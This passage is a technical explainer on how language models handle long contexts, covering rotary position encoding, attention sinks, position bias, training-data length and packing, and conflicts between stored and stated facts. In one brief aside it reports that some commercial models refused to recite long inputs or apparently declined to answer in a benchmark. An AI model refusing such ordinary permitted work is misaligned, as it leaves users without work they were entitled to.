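Raising the base avoids most of this drawback because it greatly slows the slow pairs and leaves the fastest unchanged. *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (2023) raised the base from 10,000 to 500,000. Longer windows need even larger bases, and *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) used 8 million for 64,000 tokens and 128 million for 512,000. YaRN, another common method, leaves the fast pairs unchanged, fully interpolates the slow ones and partly interpolates those in between.

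Some software increases the stretching only as a text grows, so that short texts keep their original encoding. Li points out that this conflicts with the key-value cache, which usually stores keys that RoPE has already rotated. Those rotations become wrong when the stretching changes.

With a small enough base, every pair completes a turn in training, so longer texts produce no new angles. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 2 with a base of 500 and found that its perplexity rose only gently on texts of up to 48,000 tokens. But *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) found that a model whose base is too small can keep a low perplexity while losing the ability to retrieve distant information. Perplexity can stay low because it averages over all tokens, and most of them can be predicted from nearby text.

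The slow pairs explain this loss. A key that resembles the query has an advantage over a random key that is proportional to

Σ over pairs r of cos( distance × θ(r) )

Pairs that have barely turned each contribute nearly 1, while pairs that have turned many times tend to cancel out. At a distance of 100,000 tokens, ten pairs have made less than a quarter turn if the base is 500,000. With a base of 10,000, none have, because even the slowest pair has turned almost twice. A model therefore needs some pairs that turn slowly enough to match content at long range, although training covers only a small part of their turn.

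### Long distances are rare in training

Even within the training length, a model is trained on far fewer examples of long distances between tokens than of short ones. A sequence of L tokens contains L − i pairs that are i tokens apart. A sequence of 2,048 tokens therefore has 2,047 pairs of neighbouring tokens, but only one pair at the maximum distance, the first and last tokens.

If every document filled the context window, a quarter of all token pairs would be at least half a window apart, and 6% would be at least three-quarters of a window apart. Many documents are shorter, so the actual shares are lower. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that they were below 20% and 5% in SlimPajama, a widely used collection of training text.

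They trained two models with 1.3 billion weights on this text, one with a 2,048-token window and the other with 4,096, and measured the longest text in which each could find at least two of four hidden numbers. The model with the longer window reached about 1,400 tokens after training on 400 billion tokens, while the other needed about a trillion to get there. But both models reached 1,280 tokens after their training had covered that distance about 100 billion times. How often a model trains on a given distance seems to matter more than its nominal window.

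An and colleagues also tested this without retraining. Their method, STRING, subtracts a fixed amount from long distances, so that the model processes distant tokens as if they were at distances it was well trained on. The nearest tokens keep their true distances. Across seven open models, scores on the four-number test rose by an average of 18 points. Since the weights didn't change, the models must already have been able to use much of the distant text, but the unfamiliar distances interfered. The method loses some information about order, because two tokens at different distances can be assigned the same distance.

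*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) finds that models learn to use the pairs whose speeds suit the distances in their training data. Pairs that could represent longer distances may therefore go largely unused.

### Attention sinks and the pull of both ends

Many heads give most of their attention to the first token of the text, even when it has nothing to do with the current one. Researchers call this an attention sink. Since the attention weights must add up to one, a head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's values are much smaller than those of other tokens, so a head that attends to it adds little to the residual stream. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue that sinks protect the model from over-mixing, in which repeated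 averaging makes the vectors at different positions too similar.

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss gets a similar effect by adding a learned constant to the softmax denominator. When Gollapudi and colleagues tried this on their collection of 10,000 documents, accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 2.5%. The constant lets an attention head contribute less, but it doesn't increase the right document's weight relative to the wrong ones.

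The first token also has a more general advantage, because the causal mask lets information from early tokens reach the end of the text by many routes through the positions in between. The last token has a direct route through the residual stream. Tokens in the middle have no direct route, and they have fewer indirect routes than the first token.

A text of four tokens is enough to show the effect. Suppose each position attends equally to itself and every earlier one, and each layer keeps half of the old vector and takes half from attention. After two layers, the four tokens' shares of the final vector are

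0.26, 0.19, 0.16, 0.39

Tokens near the middle of the context have the least influence, even though no attention head is biased toward any position. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) develops this idea mathematically and reports the same U-shaped pattern in untrained GPT-2 and Qwen2 models, with or without RoPE. It also finds that ordinary training doesn't remove the pattern.

A model can still accurately retrieve a token that has little influence on average. Training also affects the pattern. In the small models of *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), performance dipped in the middle only when the training examples favoured both the beginning and the end. A theory of transformers without residual connections predicted that attention would collapse entirely onto the first token as layers were added. Large models don't behave this way, and *A Structural Theory of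 Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) attributes the difference to the residual stream.

Models can also miss information at the beginning of a text. An and colleagues found that most failures in 13 open models involved facts in the first third of the document, which is farthest from a question at the end. Llama 3.1 8B retrieved facts much less reliably at distances above 90,000 tokens, although its context window is about 131,000. The disadvantage of a distance that is rare in training can evidently outweigh the advantage of coming first. Neither effect is a permanent limit, since GPT-6 Astra retrieved the right one of eight similar items almost every time in far longer texts.

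### When length hurts despite perfect retrieval

A model may find the right information in a long text and still use it badly. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems that models usually solve and inserted filler between the evidence and the question. In a separate test, they asked Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to recite the evidence and question exactly.

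With essays as filler, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 exam problems without error at 30,000 tokens, as many as in the short version. Its accuracy in answering them still fell by 24.2%. Replacing the essays with blank spaces reduced the drop but didn't eliminate it.

Du and colleagues then masked the filler, so the models could attend only to the evidence and the question. The inputs to attention were the same as in the short problem, except that 30,000 positions separated the evidence from the question.

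| Task | Llama, no gap | Llama, gap | Mistral, no gap | Mistral, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers from a list of 50 | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Exam questions | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Distance can explain these losses, since RoPE rotates the evidence and the question much farther apart. The masked tokens received no attention, so dilution can't be the cause. In another version, the researchers put 30,000 blank spaces before the evidence and kept it right next to the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. The spaces didn't change the distance between the evidence and the question, but they could draw attention away from both and separated them from any attention sink at the start of the text.

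"Length alone" therefore covers at least two effects, and each control removes only one of them. With RoPE, removing both would make the problem almost identical to its short version.

Commercial models held up better when the filler was blank spaces. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school mathematics and 1.0 on exam questions, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 on mathematics. A Claude model lost 67.6 points on exam questions, which would leave it at 14.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It may have declined to answer or used the wrong format. Du and colleagues didn't measure exact recitation in the commercial models, which sometimes refused to recite long inputs, so they established perfect retrieval only for the two open models.

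All five models date from 2024 or early 2025. The comparison by Belcak and colleagues gives indirect evidence about newer models. On questions about document sets of around 100,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well with everything in its prompt as when it searched, so length seems to have hurt its performance very little there. Claude Opus 4.5 did much better when it searched, but unlike the 2025 experiment, that test didn't separate retrieval from reasoning.

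Shortening the prompt recovers much of the loss. Du and colleagues had a model first copy out the relevant evidence, then answer from a new prompt containing only that copy and the question. On mathematics problems accompanied by about 26,000 tokens of essays, Mistral's accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. Any evidence the model fails to copy is missing from the second prompt.

### What other designs give up

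Other designs change how a model gets access to earlier text, mostly to reduce the cost of long inputs.

| Design | Work per new token as the text grows | Main sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | Grows in proportion | Speed and memory |
| Sparse attention | Grows slowly or stays constant | Any token the selection misses |
| Recurrent layers | Stays constant | Details that don't fit in a fixed-size state |
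| Hybrid of recurrent and attention layers | Grows, but more slowly | Some detail in one kind of layer, some speed in the other |
| Training on the text while reading it | Stays constant | Exact access to distant text |

Sparse attention reduces dilution by giving weight to only some of the earlier tokens. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces the softmax with α-entmax, which can set low weights to exactly zero. A head can then keep the same attention pattern however much irrelevant text is added. But computing a score for every token before discarding most of them doesn't by itself save much work, so faster designs also need a way to choose tokens that takes little computation.

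The company Subquadratic sells a model built on such a method. Its *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (December 2, 2026) reports a context window of 4 million tokens and a score of 92.6% at that length on the RULER tests. It also reports that each attention layer needs 575 times less computation than a dense one to read a prompt of that size. All these figures are the company's own. The company also reports that the first token of a reply takes 10 seconds for a million-token prompt and 45 seconds for 4 million, which fits the claim that work grows in proportion to length. With dense attention, four times the text would need up to 16 times the attention computation.

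Recurrent layers, such as those in Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, update a fixed-size state at each token instead of storing every token separately. They can use an early detail later only if the state still contains it. NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* (2026) reports that these models fall further behind full-attention models at predicting text as the context grows. Hybrid models keep some attention layers for exact lookup, but those layers still need a cache that grows with the context, and dilution can still affect them.

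The third approach stores the text in the model's weights. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), the model keeps training on next-token prediction as it reads, and its original training prepares it to learn well this way. NVIDIA, whose researchers helped develop the method, reports that a 3-billion-weight version predicted text better than full attention at 128,000 tokens, and ran 2.7 times as fast at that length and 35 times as fast at 2 million.

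A model can get better at prediction without being able to retrieve a particular sentence, as the experiments with small RoPE bases showed. The weight updates compress what the model reads, whereas full attention keeps keys and values for every token. The original training is also slower. According to NVIDIA's post, it takes 3.4 times as long on short texts because software doesn't yet support the necessary calculations. Because each text changes the weights differently, users can no longer share a single copy of all the weights.

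## Why training on web text rewards local prediction

Architecture is only part of the reason why models use distant text poorly. The text they learn from may be another part. The argument goes like this:

1. Most web documents are short.
2. Developers pack unrelated documents together to fill the context window, so much of the distant text in a training sequence is irrelevant.
3. Even in a long document, most tokens are predictable from the text just before them.
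4. The loss averages over all tokens, so the few that depend on distant text hardly affect it.
5. Training therefore gives a model little reward for learning to use distant text.

Researchers can check most of this by measuring texts and models, but the conclusion is causal, so testing it requires changing the training data.

### Document lengths

Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, measured the length of documents in public collections of training text:

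| Collection | Kind of text | Median length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | Web pages | 244 |
| FineWeb | Web pages | 388 |
| DCLM | Web pages | 614 |
| FinePDFs | PDFs from the web | 1,230 |
| UK Hansard | Parliamentary debates | 45,251 |
| Dolma, books only | Books | 77,297 |

The records of the original measurements are incomplete, but Freeburg repeated the measurements for the three web collections and got similar results. Legal and government documents tend to be longer than web pages. In *The KL3M Data Project* (2025), their median length is 1,855 tokens, and more than one in six exceed 8,000.

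Median document length understates how much of a model's training text comes from long documents, because each one contributes far more tokens. Foppiano (2026) found in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* that 3% of the PDFs in one web crawl held half of the text. In *finepdfs-edu-32*, a collection of 18.2 million educational PDFs, only 0.3% of documents have more than 131,072 tokens, the context window of Llama 3.1 8B, but they must contain at least a tenth of the collection's tokens. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection from German academic websites, documents of that size hold a quarter of all tokens, although the median web page has 337.

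Long documents therefore make up more of the training text than the medians suggest. Not all of them are useful for learning long-range skills, since a long file can be a catalogue of unrelated entries. Books are more dependable, but they have almost disappeared from open collections. According to Freeburg, books made up about 15% of The Pile in 2020 and 0.2% of Dolma in 2024, and Dolma's latest version has no source of books.

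### Packing documents into a window

Models train on sequences of a fixed length, such as 8,192 tokens in Llama 3's initial training. To make these sequences, a program joins documents end to end, with a marker after each one, and cuts the result into equal pieces. A piece of 8,192 tokens can hold 21 documents of FineWeb's median length.

*SkyLadder* (2025) describes a common setup in which each position can attend to everything before it in the sequence, including other documents. Those documents often don't help predict the current one, a problem that *Improving Continual Pre-training Through Seamless Data Packing* (2025) credits Shi and colleagues with identifying. An attention head that looks far back then mostly picks up irrelevant text, so training probably pushes it towards nearby text.

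Developers can instead mask the other documents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sequences of 16,000 tokens in which each token attends only to its own document. This removes the noise but adds no long-range examples. A token in a 388-token document has at most 387 earlier tokens to attend to, however large the window is.

Cutting also breaks up the long documents that could have supplied such examples. *Moby-Dick* has about 285,000 tokens, so an 8,192-token window splits it into 35 pieces. Beam's developers also shuffle the pieces of each document so that no batch comes mostly from a single book. A model may therefore train on the whole novel without ever having its first and last chapters in the same window.

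Best-fit packing cuts up fewer documents by placing each one whole in a window with enough free space. This doesn't work for documents longer than the window, for which the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) lists three options: splitting them, splitting them with some overlap, or leaving them out.

### How much context a token needs

The most direct evidence for local predictability comes from Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*. They define a token's minimal context length as the smallest number of preceding tokens that lets a model predict it correctly and confidently:

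minimal context length = smallest ℓ for which the right token ranks first and leads the runner-up by at least 0.2

The lead is a difference in probability, so 0.55 against 0.30 would pass.

They took passages from government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters, each 6,000 to 7,000 tokens long, and from three kinds of shorter document. For each sampled token, they let the model attend to only the last 32 tokens, then added earlier tokens in steps until the prediction passed. They masked the earlier text rather than deleting it, so the remaining tokens kept their positions. With Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, 75% to 80% of the sampled predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens, even in the long documents.

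The sample included only tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently when it had the full text. Vakilian and colleagues used this filter to measure the language rather than the models' weaknesses, but it may bias the result. Suppose a name in a report is predictable only from a passage 5,000 tokens earlier. If the model fails to use that passage, it gets the name wrong, and the study excludes a token that would count against its hypothesis.

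The filter also removes tokens that no amount of context would make predictable, so the size of the bias is unclear. If a model predicted 60% of all tokens well enough to pass the filter, and 80% of those needed little context, the study would have shown local predictability for only 48% of the text.

A second measure partly avoids this problem by comparing all of the model's next-token probabilities with and without the earlier text, which doesn't require the model to be right. Short contexts still dominated, but less strongly. When the two sets of probabilities had to match very closely, many more predictions needed a large part of the text.

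Vakilian and colleagues also tested whether models favour words that fit the nearby text. They compared each model's predictions from the full text with its predictions from the last 32 tokens alone. When the two differed by more than a small amount, the researchers raised the probability of the words that the full text had made more likely. On questions about stories, this increased Llama 3 8B's score from 24.0 to 32.0 and Qwen2 7B's from 33.6 to 38.5. The models had evidently retrieved useful information from the distant text but given it too little weight, though the experiment doesn't show that their training text caused this.

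Headings can make local prediction even easier. A chapter title marks the end of a scene in a few tokens, where a reader would otherwise have to work it out from the story. When Freeburg deleted such lines from novels, five base models predicted the prose after them less well. Nobody has yet measured how much training on text with headings affects a model's ability to use long-range context.

### What long-range skill earns

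Suppose that 1% of tokens depend on distant text, and that learning to use it would lower the loss on each of them by 2 nats, the unit of a loss calculated with natural logarithms. The average loss then changes by

0.01 × 2 = 0.02

A gain of 2 nats is large for a single token, because it makes the right answer about 7.4 (e²) times as probable. But the model would lower its average loss by the same amount if it made each of the other 99% of tokens about 2% more probable. If half of the 1% are in documents that packing has cut in the wrong place, the possible gain in average loss falls from 0.02 to 0.01 nats.

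A small reward can still affect what a model learns, because 1% of a trillion training tokens is ten billion predictions, and training keeps lowering the loss wherever it can. By this argument, models should learn to use distant text, but late and incompletely.

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that as a model with 1.7 billion weights trained, its predictions from short contexts quickly came close to their final quality, while those from long contexts improved much more slowly.

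### How dependence fades with distance

Distant text can help a model predict what comes next. Scheibner and colleagues measured how prediction loss on C4, in bits per character, changes as a model gets more of the preceding text. The loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters, or some 2,000 tokens, although in poetry it seemed to level off earlier. They used only documents of at least 4,096 tokens for these measurements. Most C4 documents are far shorter, so only a small share of the dataset's documents contain these long-range dependencies.

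As the context grew, a rising share of tokens became almost certain, and the rest became slightly easier to predict. These two effects contributed about equally to the fall in average uncertainty.

Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, extended the measurements to about 131,000 tokens, using 500 historical books and 500 scientific documents. They calculated how much the cost per token falls each time the context doubles from C to 2C:

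gain( C → 2C ) ≈ constant × C^(−η)

In four Llama and Qwen models, η was between 0.27 and 0.38. At η = 0.3, each doubling provides 81% of the benefit of the one before, and a doubling ten steps later provides one-eighth of the benefit. That later doubling adds 1,024 times as much text, so its average benefit per added token is about 8,000 times smaller.

At the longest distances measured, the gain had not reached zero and showed no sign of levelling off. *L²M* (2025) had found a similar power law for the information that neighbouring stretches of text share. For computer code, by contrast, the gain stayed roughly constant up to about 1,000 characters before it started to fall.

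Distant text helps prediction through its order as well as its words, so it does more than reveal the topic or the writer's vocabulary. Lufkin and colleagues tested this by shuffling the earlier text in chunks of 24, 240 or 2,400 tokens, leaving the chunk next to the predicted passage in place. The shuffled text was less useful, especially with small chunks, though some of the decline may have come from the models' unfamiliarity with shuffled text.

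These results fit the finding that most tokens need little context. Average loss can keep falling with more context because a minority of tokens benefit greatly and many others benefit slightly.

### Why perplexity hides long-range failure

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. Since the loss barely rewards long-range skill, perplexity barely reflects long-range failure. Suppose ten tokens in a 1,000-token text depend on distant information. Model A uses that information and has an average loss of 0.5 on those ten tokens. Model B can't use it and has an average loss of 2.5 on them. Both have an average loss of 2 on the other 990.

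| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, all tokens | 1.985 | 2.005 |
| Perplexity, all tokens | 7.28 | 7.43 |
| Perplexity, the ten tokens only | 1.65 | 12.18 |

The models look almost equal when measured by ordinary perplexity. That is why a model with too small a rotary base could keep a low perplexity while losing the ability to retrieve distant text.

LongPPL, which Lizhe Fang and colleagues introduced in 2024, calculates perplexity over the important tokens only. A reference model selects these "key tokens" by predicting each token twice, once with a long context and once with a short one. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Long Documents Matter?*, give the two conditions:

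log p( token | long context ) − log p( token | short context ) > α

log p( token | long context ) > β

Vakilian and colleagues used this test with α set to 2 and β set to −1, so the long context has to make the token at least 7.4 times as probable and bring its probability to at least 37%. The second condition excludes tokens that remain hard to predict even with the long context.

LongPPL shares a weakness with minimal context length. If the reference model misses a long-range connection, the token that depends on it doesn't count as a key token, so the score can't measure whether another model finds the connection.

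### Testing the explanation by changing the data

If the training text causes part of the problem, better text should improve long-range skill in the same model. Jia and colleagues at Tencent tested this on Qwen2.5-3B. They extended its context window to 128,000 tokens and trained each version on 6 billion tokens, changing only which documents they used and how they combined them to fill the training sequences.

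They first compared packed documents with randomly chosen natural documents of at least 128,000 tokens. They scored the models on RULER, the artificial tests mentioned earlier, and on HELMET, which includes recall, question answering and re-ranking of search results. The scores differed little at 8,000 tokens. At 128,000, the models trained on natural documents scored about 2.5 points higher on HELMET and 3.3 points higher on RULER. The packed documents came from a different pool, so differences in content may have contributed to the gap.

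They then compared ways to choose among the natural long documents. The most successful method kept a document if more than 5% of its first 64,000 tokens, excluding the opening 4,096, were key tokens as defined by LongPPL. LongFilter and Prospector are earlier methods that also look for long-range dependencies.

| How the researchers chose long documents | HELMET | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 51.05 | 78.03 |
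| Prospector | 51.98 | 78.41 |
| LongFilter | 53.37 | 79.68 |
| Share of key tokens | 55.59 | 81.31 |

Averaged over several text lengths and three training runs, choosing by key tokens added 4.54 points on HELMET and 3.28 on RULER. The RULER gain is cleaner evidence because the researchers used HELMET to set the 5% threshold. Filtering for general quality did no better than random choice, and neither did asking another language model whether parts of a document depended on each other.

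The gains were mostly in retrieval. At 128,000 tokens, the recall score on HELMET rose from 62.8 to 83.5, and retrieval on RULER rose by about eight points. Variable tracking and aggregation, which includes counting, did not improve consistently and were slightly worse at that length. A likely reason is that a token is easiest to predict from distant text when it repeats something, such as a name. Documents full of such tokens train a model to find and copy, but not to combine many items.

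In a further test, Jia and colleagues mixed long documents with short ones, and included a version trained only on packed short documents:

| Model and test | Short only | Short and random long | Short and selected long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, RULER average | 77.2 | 78.6 | 81.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, RULER at 256,000 tokens | 67.4 | 73.1 | 77.2 |
| OLMo 3-7B, RULER at 256,000 tokens | 43.7 | 53.1 | 55.9 |
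| Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning, MRCR | 24.6 | 25.0 | 25.6 |

The results support the causal claim, since long documents improved every score and selected long documents improved them further. But they also limit how much the claim explains. Packed short documents alone produced most of Qwen2.5-3B's improvement, and after fine-tuning, the best data gained only one point on MRCR, which tests whether a model can tell similar items apart. The models had also completed their original training on other text, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if long documents were common from the start.

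Other developers have had different results. *Olmo 3* (2025) found filters based on key tokens no better than judging documents by how well a standard program could compress them. Jia and colleagues got a similar result when they copied Olmo 3's rule of keeping the middle 60% of documents, so the benefit seems to depend on a strict threshold. Jia and colleagues also cite Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, whose developers found that repacking their existing training mixture into longer sequences was enough.

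### A separate stage for long documents

Most developers train first on short sequences, because attention over long ones is expensive, and extend the window in a later stage. For Olmo 3, an open model family, the stage worked as follows:

1. The team took a model that had trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, raised the limit to 65,536 and adjusted its rotary encoding.
2. It collected long documents, mainly scientific PDFs, and removed the 20% that compressed best and the 20% that compressed worst. Very compressible text is often repetitive, and text that hardly compresses is often garbled.
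3. It mixed 34% long-document data with 66% shorter text. In a trial with these proportions reversed, scores on ordinary short tasks fell by 2.5 points instead of 0.8.
4. It used best-fit packing and masked attention between documents. The usual method of joining and cutting would have left many long documents in pieces.
5. It trained the 7-billion-weight model on 50 billion tokens of this mixture, and the 32-billion-weight model on 100 billion.

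The objective is still to predict the next token. The stage changes how often distant text is available and useful, but each token counts as much as before.

For the smaller Olmo model, the stage made up less than 1% of about 6 trillion training tokens, and the long documents in it made up about 0.3% of that total. Other developers used between under 20 billion tokens, for Nemotron Nano 2, and 840 billion, for DeepSeek V3.1. More training helped Olmo 3, particularly on longer texts. But *Information Abundance Paradox* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) found that longer training windows can also reduce the knowledge that a model stores in its weights.

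### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Natural documents rarely ask a reader to count or combine things from many pages, so developers add text that does. The Olmo team generated such text using a model with a short context window, so they didn't need one that could already handle long documents. They divided each document into sections of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens and used word statistics to find each section's most distinctive phrases. A program then collected up to eight short extracts about each phrase, and the model wrote a task from them.

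Some tasks asked how many times certain words occurred in the section. Others combined the extracts into a summary, quiz or debate. The team inserted the tasks into the document, so that predicting the answers required information from many earlier places in the text. Documents with these tasks made up nearly half of the long text in Olmo 3's mixture, and they improved the model's RULER scores. RULER also includes counting tasks, so part of the gain may come from practice on similar questions.

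Training on long synthetic documents may improve prediction on shorter texts too. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that models trained on long documents built from synthetic text improved at predicting both documents with a median length of 304 tokens and a longer group with a median of 1,230.

Reinforcement learning changes what training rewards. The model writes a complete answer, a program checks it, and training makes successful answers more likely. If the answer depends on one sentence 50,000 tokens back, a model that misses it can lose the whole reward. In next-token prediction, the same miss would only slightly raise a loss averaged over thousands of tokens. Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds, since otherwise there are no successful answers to reinforce.

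Text length matters here too. *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) rewards models for reconstructing documents. Training on the longest available books, papers and code improved a Qwen2.5 model with a million-token window. Randomly chosen documents helped less, and the shortest ones didn't improve it.

### How far models still learn from web text

By volume, the description still largely fits open models. Olmo 3's 7-billion-weight version received about 97% of its training in the first stage, on short sequences drawn mostly from the web. The next 100 billion tokens included mathematics, code, instructions and step-by-step reasoning written by other models. In a test of an earlier mixture, adding the instructions and reasoning raised the average score from 48.8 to 50.7. The long-document stage followed those 100 billion tokens, and the reasoning version then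 went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The later stages are small, but developers choose their content to teach particular skills. According to Jia and colleagues, the Chinese model GLM-5's developers extended its context window to 200,000 tokens by training it on natural long documents, code repositories and synthetic records of agents at work. In an agent's record, a command may depend on an error message from hundreds of steps earlier, a longer dependency than a 388-token web page can contain.

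Companies with the strongest models publish much less about their data. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on MRCR shows that a model can overcome whatever bias towards nearby text its early training creates. OpenAI hasn't released comparisons showing how much longer documents, reinforcement learning or architectural changes contributed to this.

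## How training divides knowledge between weights and context

If a user writes in a prompt that the Space Needle is in Paris and then asks which city it is in, the prompt contradicts the answer stored in the model's weights, "Seattle". Which city the model names depends on the model, how well it learned the fact and, to a large degree, the exact wording of the question.

### Heads that carry the two answers

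*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) created this conflict with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Pairing every country with every other country's capital produced 62,992 prompts. Pythia 1.4B gave the stored answer (Warsaw in this example) 43% of the time and the stated one (London) 26% of the time.

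To find the attention heads responsible, they calculated how much each head's output at the last token raised the score of "Warsaw" compared with "London", much as Chughtai and colleagues did for the Colosseum. They picked out a "memory head" in layer 15 that consistently raised the score of stored answers, and an "in-context head" in layer 19 that did the same for stated ones. When they multiplied the memory head's value vectors by −0.7, the model gave the stated answer 86% of the time and the stored one 4% of the time. A negative multiplier makes the head subtract what it would normally add, so this is a stronger intervention than switching the head off. Shifting the model towards stored answers was harder, as strengthening the memory head raised their share only from 43% to 50%, perhaps because feed-forward layers also supply the fact.

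The memory head's weights mostly promote place names. The same intervention failed on CounterFact, which covers many other subjects, so the head doesn't control the use of stored knowledge in general.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) found in *Competition of Mechanisms* that a model can give a stored answer instead of one stated in the prompt because attention heads suppress the stated one. They used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small chose the stated answer 96% of the time. Two heads in its last two layers contributed about 70% of the effect against that answer. Both attended to the stated word, "Google", and lowered its score rather than raising the score of "Apple". When the researchers multiplied these heads' attention to the stated word by five, the share of stored answers rose from 4% to 50%.

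Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues reproduced the main results in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) but found that these results depended on the prompts. More than half of the prompts were about vehicles or computers, whose names usually include the company's name, as in "Honda Aviator". In most other categories, the stated answer still usually won after the intervention. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing the most influential heads raised the share of stored answers only from 15% to 22%.

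Removing an attention head can also have opposite effects depending on how the context presents a false answer. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) removed heads from Gemma 2B and tested it with either a single false sentence or a coherent passage supporting the false answer. Removing one head in layer 9 raised the probability of the false answer by 13 points with the sentence but lowered it by 17 points with the passage. Two of the four heads with the largest effects in the single-sentence test reversed in this way.

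The effects of changing several attention heads don't simply add up. With the passage in the prompt, the probability of the stored answer was 0.03. It rose to 0.24 when Li and colleagues changed the three most effective components, but only to 0.14 when they changed ten. Changing an early head alters the input to later ones, which may then behave differently.

This makes it harder to control a model by removing one type of head, as *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) does. Researchers also disagree about how separate the two sources are. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work from 2025 in which stored and stated knowledge used largely different attention circuits, and neither directly suppressed the other. The two heads in GPT-2 small did suppress the stated answer, so the mechanism may differ between models.

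### What decides the winner

Yu and colleagues found that Pythia models gave the stored answer more often for countries that appeared more often in their training text. Larger models also gave it more often, starting with the countries mentioned most often. This fits the evidence that repetition strengthens a fact in the weights.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the test on 31 open models, including Qwen3 and Ministral-3, and added five other kinds of fact. Larger models again tended to favour stored answers. Some of this difference arises because small models have stored fewer of the facts. For example, GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models couldn't identify who wrote any of the books in the test, even without conflicting context.

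The effect of frequency was clear in 17 of the 31 models but absent in Qwen3 14B and 32B. Both Qwen models trained on 36 trillion tokens, which may have been enough for them to firmly store the capitals of even the least-mentioned countries. Fouilhé and colleagues also had to estimate frequency from general word counts, which may not match Qwen's training text.

Wording had a much larger effect. After the statement that Poland's capital is London, Qwen3 14B never gave the stored answer to "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". When the prompt instead continued "Of course, the capital of Poland is", it preferred the stored answer 95% of the time. Each figure is an average over 2,000 prompts of that form. This may be because "of course" often introduces well-known facts in ordinary text, but the experiment didn't test this.

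Copying from context also depends on wording. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence about the iPhone with a question, GPT-2 small gave the answer stored in its weights 50% of the time, up from 5%. A reworded question gives an induction head less text to match.

Several other changes to the prompt can affect the result:

- **Repetition.** Stating the false capital twice made Pythia models choose it 85% to 97% of the time. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) found that this has limits, since some predictions never change however often the prompt repeats a false answer.
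- **Supporting detail.** Replacing the false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models give the stated answer more often, with a median increase of 19 percentage points.
- **Unrelated text.** A paragraph about plant cells between the statement and the question raised Pythia 2.8B's share of stated answers from 29% to 93%, but lowered the share in many Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models.

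Post-training has no consistent effect on how often models give stored answers. It lowered the rate by 13 points on average in Qwen3 models and raised it by 21 points in the instruction-following versions of Ministral-3.

Being certain of a fact does little to stop a model from following a passage that contradicts it. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single conflicting passage at least 94% of the time, even on the facts they were most certain of. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that a fact's changeability is a better predictor than its popularity of whether a model resists conflicting context. Models were less likely to follow the context on facts that change over time or that people dispute.

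### When training favours context

The training loss helps explain why a model might learn to use one source instead of the other. For a loss of −log p, the upward push on the correct token's score in one training step is proportional to

1 − p( correct token )

Suppose a model gives someone's birthplace a probability of 0.05, so the push is 0.95. If an earlier sentence states the birthplace and an attention head can copy it, the probability might be 0.95 and the push only 0.05. Training then does much less to store the birthplace in the weights. Similarly, with the single biographies, the model learned to predict an employer from the facts before it rather than from the person's name.

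Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested which kinds of training data lead a model to rely on its weights and which lead it to rely on its context, in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained small transformers on sequences of eight handwritten characters, each followed by a number as its label. The model then had to give the label of a ninth character. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise it. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could copy its label instead.

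Two tests separately measured the model's use of context and its use of knowledge stored in its weights. One used new characters with randomly assigned labels, so the model could get the labels only from the context. The other used familiar characters that didn't appear among the eight examples in the context, so the model had to rely on its weights.

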